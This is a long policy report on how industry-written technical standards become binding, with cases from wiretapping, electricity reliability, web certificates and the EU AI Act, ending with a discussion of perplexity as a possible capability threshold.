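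Privacy groups had no seats in the wiretapping case, but the National Commission on Forensic Science included defence lawyers and independent scientists among its roughly 30 voting members, alongside prosecutors, judges, police and laboratory directors. The Justice Department and NIST created the commission in 2013, after a scientific review found that many forensic methods, such as matching bite marks, lacked a sound basis.

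The commission could only advise the attorney general, but it had some success. In 2016 the Justice Department told its experts to stop testifying to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase with no scientific meaning. Members could also apply pressure by leaving. In January 2015 the department ruled that the commission could not discuss how much forensic evidence prosecutors must share before trial. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, resigned in protest, and the department reversed the ruling within days.

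That pressure depended on officials who cared about the commission's reputation. In April 2017 the new attorney general, Jeff Sessions, let the commission's charter expire, although several of its scientists had asked him to renew it. He did not need a vote of Congress, and the members had no practical way to challenge the decision in court.

Defence lawyers lost a formal channel to the attorney general about how prosecutors use forensic evidence, but the technical work continued in a separate group that NIST had set up in 2014. Its committees of forensic practitioners, scientists and lawyers review technical standards and list the ones they endorse, more than 200 so far. Laboratories adopt them voluntarily unless a state, an accreditation body or a court requires more.

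### What a petition gave that a seat did not

CDT had no vote on J-STD-025, but the FCC had to answer its petition in writing and defend that answer in court. CDT (2009) lists the public's chance to take part among the Act's checks and balances. By contrast, although the forensic commission's members could make recommendations, the attorney general could end the commission without answering them.

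The privacy groups won little. Every capability the court struck down was reinstated, and both features CDT had challenged stayed. The lasting technical change was the ability to turn off the collection of dialled digits.

The litigation also settled some legal questions in their favour. The Justice Department conceded in court that a pen register order does not by itself entitle police to a phone's location. The judges ruled that the standard could not give police the contents of packets without proper authority, and corrected the FCC, which had seemed to think otherwise. These limits applied to every phone company and, unlike the forensic commission's influence, did not depend on an official's goodwill.

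CDT had help from telephone associations, which were on its side in the case and opposed the punch list because it would cost them money. The court's criticism of the FCC's cost analysis did not apply to antenna location or packet data, because industry had already put both in its standard. This left a privacy group with fewer arguments against those two requirements.

A seat on the drafting committee might have helped most with those two features, before they became everyone else's starting point. The FCC refused to re-examine parts of the standard that no petition had contested, and three privacy groups objected that this refusal shielded industry's work from public scrutiny. But a seat without a veto would probably have changed little, because first the police and then the companies could outvote everyone else on the committee.

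Police can also use the FCC and the courts to widen surveillance. In 2004 several agencies asked the FCC to clarify how the Act applied to broadband. The FCC extended it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Universities and privacy groups challenged the decision, but a divided D.C. Circuit (2006) upheld it. The FCC again left industry to write the technical standards, and said in the Federal Register that it would be premature to intervene unless somebody petitioned.

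## How do standards written by industry become binding?

By 2006 the FBI had never sought a fine under the wiretapping law. Penalties are much more common in two other fields where companies write most of the rules. American power companies pay fines for breaking reliability standards because a federal law makes those standards enforceable. Companies that issue security certificates for websites can lose that entire business if browser makers stop accepting their certificates, which they can do without any law.

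### A federal law behind the power industry's rules

On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, while a software fault kept alarms from sounding in the local utility's control room. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that the utility had broken several reliability rules written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which began in 1968 as a council of utilities. The rules were voluntary, and NERC had no power to punish anyone for breaking them.

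Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, certifies one organisation to write them, and in 2006 it chose NERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject. It cannot write the text itself, and it must by law give due weight to NERC's technical expertise.

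The first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007, although FERC had already ordered changes to 56 of them. FERC has often approved flawed standards while demanding better ones, because a rejection would leave no enforceable rule in the meantime.

### How the ballot works

A drafting team, mostly industry engineers, writes a standard and publishes it for comment. Ten groups, called segments, then vote on it. Six are in the power business: owners of transmission lines, regional grid operators, utilities that supply customers, smaller utilities that depend on other companies' lines, generators, and traders. The other four are large customers, small customers, government bodies, and the regional organisations that enforce the standards.

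A standard passes if at least three quarters of the registered voters return a ballot and the weighted vote in favour reaches two thirds. To get the weighted vote, NERC calculates the share in favour within each segment, then averages those shares, giving less weight to segments with fewer than ten votes.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) include an imaginary ballot in which transmission owners vote 200 to 40 in favour, generators vote 10 to 7 against, and six other segments vote in favour. A simple count gives 346 votes to 116, or 75%. Averaging the share in favour across the eight segments gives 68.6%, so the standard narrowly passes. Neither customer segment votes for or against, and the calculation excludes both. If customers stay away from a real ballot, the companies' share of the decision grows.

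NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) says that no two interests may dominate the process and that no single interest can defeat a proposal. But a large utility can vote in four segments if it owns lines, supplies customers, generates power and trades it. If all four segments opposed a standard, it would get at most 60% of the vote and fail. The six power-business segments also hold only 60% of the vote, so they could not pass a standard on their own.

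### Audits, fines and secrecy

Six regional organisations audit power companies under NERC's supervision. Companies also report many of their own breaches, partly because self-reporting can reduce the fine. The regional body proposes a penalty, which the company can accept or contest. NERC files any resulting penalty with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it. The maximum penalty is about $1.5 million a day for each violation.

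In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against an unnamed utility for 127 breaches of its cybersecurity standards, 13 of which NERC considered serious. The company had reported most of them itself, and it agreed to pay and to improve its security. Journalists soon identified it as Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities. The fine equalled about four hours of Duke's revenue, so the embarrassment and the cost of the security improvements may have mattered more.

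Fines are the main penalty for violating the standards, but some organisations that must comply cannot be fined. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the law does not allow FERC to fine federal agencies, some of which run dams and transmission lines.

NERC publishes its security standards but keeps much of the compliance evidence secret. In 2013 gunmen damaged a substation in California, and in March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security, which it did. Under that standard, companies keep their security assessments on their own premises and auditors inspect them there, so there is no central file of weak points to steal. NERC (2026) listed a fourth version of the standard for its board to adopt at a mid-year meeting.

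Since 2020, FERC and NERC have also withheld their entire filings on cybersecurity penalties because the details could help attackers, so outsiders cannot judge whether those fines are proportionate to the violations.

### Twelve years to a cold-weather rule

In February 2011 a cold snap disabled power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and millions of customers lost power. Federal investigators recommended that plant owners protect their equipment from freezing. FERC could have ordered a standard but did not, and NERC issued voluntary guidance instead.

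In February 2021, power plants in the region froze again. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025). That November, an official report made 28 recommendations, including stronger standards.

| Standard | Sent to FERC | Approved | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
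| Cold-weather plans | June 2021 | August 2021 | April 2023 |
| Freeze protection, version 1 | October 2022 | February 2023 | Replaced before it took effect |
| Freeze protection, version 2 | February 2024 | June 2024 | October 2024 |
| Freeze protection, version 3 | April 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |

Drafting of the cold-weather plans had begun after a milder failure in 2018, so NERC could send them to FERC just four months after the 2021 storm. But they did not take effect until April 2023, twelve years after the first disaster, according to JD Supra. Four months before that, in December 2022, another storm caused widespread plant failures.

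The freeze-protection standard requires owners to prepare for a temperature so low that local weather has been colder in only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000, or about four hours in an average winter. *FERC Issues Order on Cold Weather Reliability Standards* reports that FERC found undefined terms, broad exemptions and long compliance periods in version 1. FERC still approved the standard but ordered changes.

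RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened Ballots* reported that industry voters had rejected the improved standard, version 2, twice by the time NERC shortened the period for the next ballot. Version 2 still let owners avoid protective work by citing "unreasonable cost" or "good business practices". FERC approved it in June 2024 but gave NERC nine months to define the exemptions and check each claim.

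Voters then rejected two drafts of version 3, in November and December 2024, according to NERC's *EOP-012-3* (2025). To meet FERC's deadline, NERC invoked Section 321, a special power that lets its board adopt a standard that voters have rejected. NERC had created this power after FERC objected in 2010 that companies could use the ballot to block a standard FERC had ordered. NERC staff and members of the drafting team prepared a new text, took comments for 45 days and sent it to FERC in April 2025.

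### Does the regulator prevent capture?

Companies that vote on their own rules have a reason to weaken them, but FERC can demand stronger ones, as it did with versions 1 and 2. Version 3 removed the references to unreasonable cost and required an enforcement body to approve each exemption.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and a council of grid operators generally supported version 3 but objected to an exemption that still let owners skip freeze protection if the expense would make them close a plant early or cancel a new one. They doubted that auditors could judge such claims objectively. The Union of Concerned Scientists also warned that an organisation vouching for some exemptions might belong to the same corporate group as the plant's owner.

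FERC refused to change the text. It found no evidence of biased decisions and said that after four years of revisions, companies needed to start following a settled rule. But it brought the start date forward to cover the coming winter, and told NERC to report every two years until 2034 on how many exemptions owners request, how many they get and why.

In the cold-weather case, companies delayed a rule and kept some loopholes, but they did not control the result. The longest delay came before any vote on these drafts, in the decade when FERC could have ordered a standard but did not. A statutory power like this works as a backstop only if the regulator is willing to use it, and here the subject became urgent only after more than 200 people had died.

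NERC has since tried to speed up its process. NERC (2025) considered replacing the current ballot with a standing group of voters or with public comment alone. In February 2026 its board accepted reforms that include choosing priorities twice a year, according to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. Companies also have a say in such reforms. An earlier set of changes to the standards process failed its first industry ballot and passed the second by 183 votes to 7, according to RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*.

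The process can already move quickly. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed standards would cover sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They passed their final ballot in October, and NERC sent them to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC was already studying large loads, which helped. Power companies may also have found it easier to vote for duties that fall largely on others.

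### How browsers decide which websites to trust

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, an electronic document in which a company called a certificate authority (or issuer) vouches for the site's name and encryption key. The browser accepts the certificate only if the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers, known as a root store.

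Any issuer on the list can issue a certificate for any website, so a single dishonest one could let an attacker impersonate any site on the web (*Certificate Root Stores*, 2021). In 2011 intruders broke into a Dutch issuer, DigiNotar, and someone used a fake Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browsers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

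Certificate issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. To pass, a proposal needs two thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes. Civil society has no separate vote, although a non-profit foundation owns the browser maker Mozilla and another non-profit runs Let's Encrypt, a large issuer.

The CA/Browser Forum cannot punish anyone, but browser makers require every certificate issuer on their trusted lists to follow its rules. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) makes some of those rules stricter, and Google reserves "sole discretion" over Chrome's list. For certain breaches, Chrome stops accepting an issuer's new certificates 90 days after Google detects the problem.

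Breaches are unusually easy to find because Chrome also expects issuers to record new certificates in public logs, which anyone can search for errors. Issuers must explain their mistakes publicly too. In 2026 the Spanish issuer Firmaprofesional reported on Mozilla's public bug tracker that seven of its certificates broke a Chrome rule, and said it would accept removal rather than ask for an exemption.

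### The removal of Symantec and Entrust

On 19 January 2017, a complaint on a public Mozilla forum listed suspicious certificates issued by Symantec, an American security company that was then one of the largest certificate issuers. An investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision and had known about their security problems for some time, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

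Google and Mozilla had wanted to start removing Symantec in 2017. After a long public debate, Google settled on a slower timetable so that websites would have time to replace their certificates. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Entrust lost its place more quickly. In June 2024 Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that November. Existing certificates would keep working until they expired. DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates* gives later dates in November for Apple and Mozilla to do the same.

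Entrust said in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that its recent errors came from misreading the forum's rules and that the further errors it made while correcting them did not affect security. Nobody had shown that an attacker exploited the certificates. But a browser maker that waits for proof of harm may learn that an issuer is careless only after criminals have exploited its certificates, and Entrust had repeatedly promised to improve. In January 2025, Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo.

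### From 398 days to 47

A certificate can remain valid after its domain changes hands or someone steals its key. Issuers can cancel it early, but browsers do not reliably check for cancellations. Short lifetimes limit the damage and make it easier to replace outdated encryption. They also require more frequent renewals, and a website can go down if its owner forgets one.

Issuers, whose customers complained about the extra work, resisted shorter certificate lifetimes for years. They voted 24 to 1 against a shorter limit in CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), and even the browser makers were split. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), all seven browser makers that voted supported cutting the maximum from 825 days to about 13 months, but issuers voted 20 to 11 against and the proposal failed.

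Apple imposed the limit anyway, telling the forum in February 2020 that its devices would reject any certificate issued from September onward that lasted more than 398 days. *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* (Coclin, 2020) described this as a unilateral decision. Google adopted the same limit. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reported that every issuer on Mozilla's list planned to comply, and said Mozilla would pursue the limit whether or not the forum approved it. The forum then added the limit to its own rules.

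The next reduction, Apple's proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days in stages, passed without opposition. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers and all four participating browser makers in favour, with five issuers abstaining. The discussion and vote took less than eleven weeks. The issuer SSL.com has sold 198-day certificates since March 2026, and its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* gives the next limits as 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029.

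Some issuers had probably come to agree, since software can now renew certificates automatically. Others may have seen no point in voting against companies that could impose the limit without them. The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained because it thought the cut from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. TWCA warned that websites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

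### Fast decisions by a few companies

Browser makers can act quickly because their own software enforces their decisions, without inspections or court-approved fines. An update reaches most users within weeks, and the browser then shows them a full-page warning when they visit a website with a rejected certificate.

This gives a few companies great power over who can do business on the web. Google also has a conflict of interest because it runs its own issuer, which competes with the companies it can exclude. Public logs and open discussion make a purely self-interested removal harder to hide, but no independent judge decides whether an issuer should be removed.

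Browser makers have also used this power against governments. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state certificate that would let the authorities read their encrypted web traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked it. But in 2024 the European Union passed a law that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that its member states approve. Hundreds of security researchers warned that the requirement could protect an unsafe or abusive issuer, and the final text lets browsers take precautions if they have well-founded security concerns.

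A browser maker's decision has less effect inside a closed network. Google let organisations change a setting to keep accepting Entrust's certificates on their own computers. The US Defense Department already runs its own certificate authority, which its computers trust because the department installs it on them.

### Four ways to penalise a breach

Contracts provide two further routes to a penalty, through ICANN's agreements with registrars and the Pentagon's purchases of armed security.

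| Rules | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Main penalty | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity reliability | Regional auditors; companies themselves | Regional body and NERC, subject to FERC's review | Fine | The company, to FERC and then a federal court |
| Website certificates | Anyone who searches the logs; auditors; issuers themselves | Each browser maker | Rejection of the issuer's certificates | Nobody has a formal right |
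| ICANN's contracts | Mostly people who complain | ICANN's staff | Loss of accreditation | The registrar, through arbitration |
| Pentagon security contracts | Commercial auditors; officials | Contracting officials | Lost work | The company, to a contract appeals board or federal court |

Exclusion is a credible threat when customers can easily replace the company. A website can get a certificate from another issuer within minutes, but disconnecting a major utility would cut off its customers. NERC therefore relies on fines, which a large company can treat as a minor expense.

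The right of appeal protects power companies from arbitrary penalties, but if browser makers had to wait for a court, they would find it harder to remove a dangerous certificate issuer quickly. Browser makers reduce the risk of unfairness by announcing removals months ahead, although the issuer still has to persuade the company that made the decision.

Members of the public can help enforce both sets of rules. The law allows anyone to complain to FERC about a power company, but secrecy makes it hard to learn of a cybersecurity breach. A person who suspects a certificate issuer can check the public logs and post the evidence online, as happened with Symantec.

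## How have standards bodies coped with AI so far?

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to private standards committees, just as American law leaves reliability rules to the power industry. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. The most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that screens job applicants or helps police investigate crimes. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, let people oversee the system and make it accurate enough for its purpose. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

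The Act does not say how accurate a system must be or how to test it for bias. Standards have to supply those answers.

### How a private standard gains legal force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised standards organisation to write a "harmonised" standard. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then automatically counts as complying with the parts of the law it covers. The Commission described this effect, called the presumption of conformity, in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

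The presumption works like the safe harbor in the American wiretapping law. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way. For biometric systems such as face recognition, following the standards also lets the developer assess its own product instead of using an outside assessor. A weak standard could therefore remove an independent check as well as lower the requirement.

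The European Commission has more power over the text of standards than the American electricity regulator. It can refuse to cite a standard, and it can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it. But in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write specifications for AI, although it was worried about delays.

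### Why the committee fell behind

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the AI standards. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. Their members, which are national standards bodies, send experts to the committee. The formal request for standards followed in May 2023 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). The request gave the committee until April 2025.

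The committee missed that deadline. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter on AI standards gives two reasons. JTC 21 is exceptionally large and its members come from unusually varied backgrounds, so agreement is slow. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas where engineers had no established practice to write down.

The committee also could not simply adopt international standards. ISO had already published one on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled that it did not meet the Act's requirements for quality management, partly because "risk" meant different things in the two documents. Broadly, the ISO standard helps an organisation meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people.

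In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure of the standards and how they fitted together.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the wider working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go out for public comment, but if the national bodies approved it at that stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual final vote and save the comments for the next edition.

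The law firm CMS reported that some of the drafters objected to the changes, which they thought would seriously harm standard-setting. They had a point, because the changes meant that a valid objection could go unanswered until companies were already relying on the text. Under the IETF's rough consensus, a group has to answer an objection before it publishes.

The first standard, EN 18286, was approved in June 2026 and published in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision to cite it began to apply. The standard specifies how developers of high-risk systems should set up a quality management system, the procedures by which a company designs, tests, documents and monitors its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a larger set that will cover areas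 such as risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping.

Like the PSC.1 standard for armed contractors, EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, so a developer could pass an audit even if its face-recognition system often identified the wrong person.

The first standard took legal effect three years and five months after the Commission's request. The IETF takes about as long to publish a standard, and European standards take six years on average, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission wants to reduce that average to four years. The committee was late mainly because the EU had planned for a speed that standards bodies rarely reach.

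### How far the delay changed the law

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first duties would have applied.

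Late standards were an official reason for the change. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators wrote that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also cited national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment systems the Act requires, which finishing the standards on time would not have fixed.

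Politics also contributed to the delay. Large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in 2025, and the Commission presented the amendment as a way to make Europe more competitive. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment merely bought time. Legislators could have let the duties start and relied on guidance or common specifications until the standards were ready. The missing standards probably made a delay much easier to justify, but it is hard to say whether they made it unavoidable.

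The episode showed that when a legal duty cannot start until a private standards committee finishes its work, companies on the committee can postpone the duty by working slowly. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have made this problem worse by starting the duties only once the Commission found that standards and other support were ready, or at a final deadline. The law as adopted sets fixed dates, but these remove the incentive to stall only if companies believe that legislators won't move them again.

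The amendment also adds to the standards organisations' work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that would let a company comply with the AI Act and older product-safety laws together.

### Who sits on the European committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, says a few large companies dominate the committee. In its report *Bias Baked In* (2025), it counted 143 members and classed 55% as representatives of companies or consultancies and 9% as civil society. It had to work out who employed them because the official membership list doesn't give affiliations.

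By contrast, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. It was citing the results of a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025.

Both counts could be accurate. A self-employed consultant might be classed as an independent in the survey and as a business representative in the campaigners' count. The survey also combines civil society with officials and academics, so it does not show how many members speak for the public. The results are behind a login, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

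The Commission defended a large role for industry, arguing that companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. It also funds some groups with opposing interests. For their work on standards of all kinds, it gives an annual average of about €1.4 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The trade unions lead the inclusiveness group, but ECOS mostly just follows the work.

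These groups can argue for changes, but the national bodies vote. The Commission acknowledged that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of specialist skills still limit the groups' influence.

Secrecy makes that influence difficult to trace. CEN and CENELEC do not share working documents with outsiders, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted concerns about the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition. An expert who wrote an article for the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, had built a public tracker because following the work used to require access to meetings or fragments of their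 minutes.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which must disclose their members and avoid conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that the conflict rules would exclude every company that develops AI. That is a good reason to let people with an interest take part, but not to hide who employs them. Many company engineers post on the IETF's mailing lists, and readers can usually see where they work. The Commission also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

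Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the drafting and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. But she suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open, which her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions.

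### Military and intelligence systems fall outside

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor operates them. It largely covers police systems. A face-recognition tool could therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements when detectives use it, while an intelligence agency's version would not.

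Products sold for both civilian and military use remain covered, so defence companies still have an interest in the standards. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations about the planned standards. One was Helsing, which develops AI for armed forces. JTC 21 might therefore influence how some military suppliers work, but it has no say over what their weapons may do.

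### A faster code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks. Because no standard would be ready in time, the Act provided for a temporary code of practice. Work started with an online meeting on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The code missed its 2 May deadline but still took only a little over nine months.

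| | Harmonised standards for high-risk AI | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the pen | Committee of experts sent by national bodies | 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who else took part | National bodies and recognised interest groups; public comment | About 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others |
| Who decided on the text | National bodies, subject to the Commission's review | The chairs, subject to the Commission's approval |
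| Time taken | 3 years 5 months from request to first legal effect | Just over 9 months from first meeting to publication |
| Benefit of following it | Company is presumed to comply | Company can use it to show compliance, without a formal presumption |

The code was faster mainly because the participants did not have to agree. The chairs, who included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, read the comments, published three drafts and decided what to change. The code also left much of the hardest technical work to the companies. Under its safety chapter, each developer of the most capable models is meant to write its own framework for judging when a risk is unacceptable. A harmonised standard would have to provide tests that different assessors could repeat with the same result.

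By early August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European Commission has endorsed the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

Signing the code is voluntary, but every developer of a general-purpose model must obey the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must explain how they comply by other means. These requirements give the code some force.

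In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model developers had privileged access. The developers had attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. The groups also thought the drafts had become weaker, for example by making it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights.

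The arrangement gave companies more chances to test the chairs' reasoning and propose alternatives. The chairs did need to know what developers could realistically do, and Meta's refusal suggests that companies didn't get everything they wanted. With independent authors, civil society no longer has to outvote industry, but it still needs to attend the meetings where the authors hear industry's case.

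### The American consortium

The United States took a voluntary approach. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help NIST's new AI Safety Institute develop guidelines and tests. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, universities and public-interest groups. Few other AI bodies have had such a wide mix, but members could only advise and contribute research.

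The institute's mission changed under the new government. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new research agreement that dropped earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and called for reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing foreign models, opposing what the Commerce Department considered burdensome regulation abroad, and testing models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

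The members had no vote on these changes. Like the National Commission on Forensic Science, the consortium depended on officials who could redirect its work at any time. But the technical work continued. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. In February it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running software. The initiative covered how to secure agents, establish their identity and make products from different companies work together.

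NIST's guidance does not bind AI developers, and bills that would create a federal regulator are still before Congress. Agencies could make some of the guidance binding by writing it into their contracts, as the Pentagon did with the standard for armed guards.

### The International Telecommunication Union

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is one of the few standards bodies in which governments are the main members. In March 2025 it adopted a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large models that many other AI products run on. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the recommendation's supporters call it the first international standard of its kind and are now building a testing system around it. ITU recommendations are voluntary unless a country makes them law.

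China has invested heavily in this work. A state-backed Chinese research academy leads the testing project, and a new ITU group on robots and other AI with a physical body also has Chinese leaders. Arnaud Taddei, a Broadcom executive who chairs an ITU cybersecurity group, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. If Western companies stay away, open membership will not prevent Chinese organisations from having the most influence over the text, though the cause would be Western absence more than Chinese capture.

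In July 2026 the UN launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It has no members from civil society or academia, and neither the US nor the Chinese government takes part. Signatories of an open letter objected that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. The absence of civil society and academics matters less than it would in a body that could make rules, because the commission's job is to expand access to AI and build trust. But the commission could still influence which problems governments consider urgent.

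Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said at the same summit that genuinely binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

### Could perplexity serve as a speed limit?

A rule that limited how capable AI models may become would need a measure that inspectors could enforce. For example, a company might have to show it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set score. The score could be perplexity, which developers already use to track a model's progress during training.

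Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be parts of words.) If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and the passage has *N* words, then:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Lower scores are better. The measure suits a formal agreement in some ways, because a computer can calculate it with little computation and two inspectors with the same model and text should get the same number. Lower perplexity also tends to go with greater ability during the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text.

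But a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, and it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This later stage of training rewards a model for results, such as code that passes a test. Reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to work on a problem can each make a model far better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, including the damage they can cause.

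One simple way to game the score is to make all of a model's probabilities slightly more even. This usually worsens its perplexity but doesn't change which word is most likely, so the model would look weaker but remain just as useful. Inspectors could correct for this, but perhaps not for a model trained to predict the test passages badly. They would also have to agree on which passages to use and how to compare models that divide text into different tokens.

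American export controls ran into a similar problem in 2022, when Nvidia got under a limit by slowing a chip's connections while keeping its computing performance. The AI Act also relies on a precise but crude measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can estimate that number fairly well, but it leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, and developers keep finding ways to make models more capable with the same amount of training computation.

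A precise measure can still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. The AI Act uses its threshold this way, and the Commission can also designate models below it. Companies have more reason to game a measure when a single number determines whether they may continue.

### Why older standards had it easier

The encryption method AES hasn't changed since people began using it in 2001, so each year that nobody breaks it adds to the evidence that it is secure. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and a test of the old version provides little evidence about the new one. When the Commission requested its standards in May 2023, chatbots mostly answered questions. By the time the first standard took effect, companies were selling agents that could work for hours with other software.

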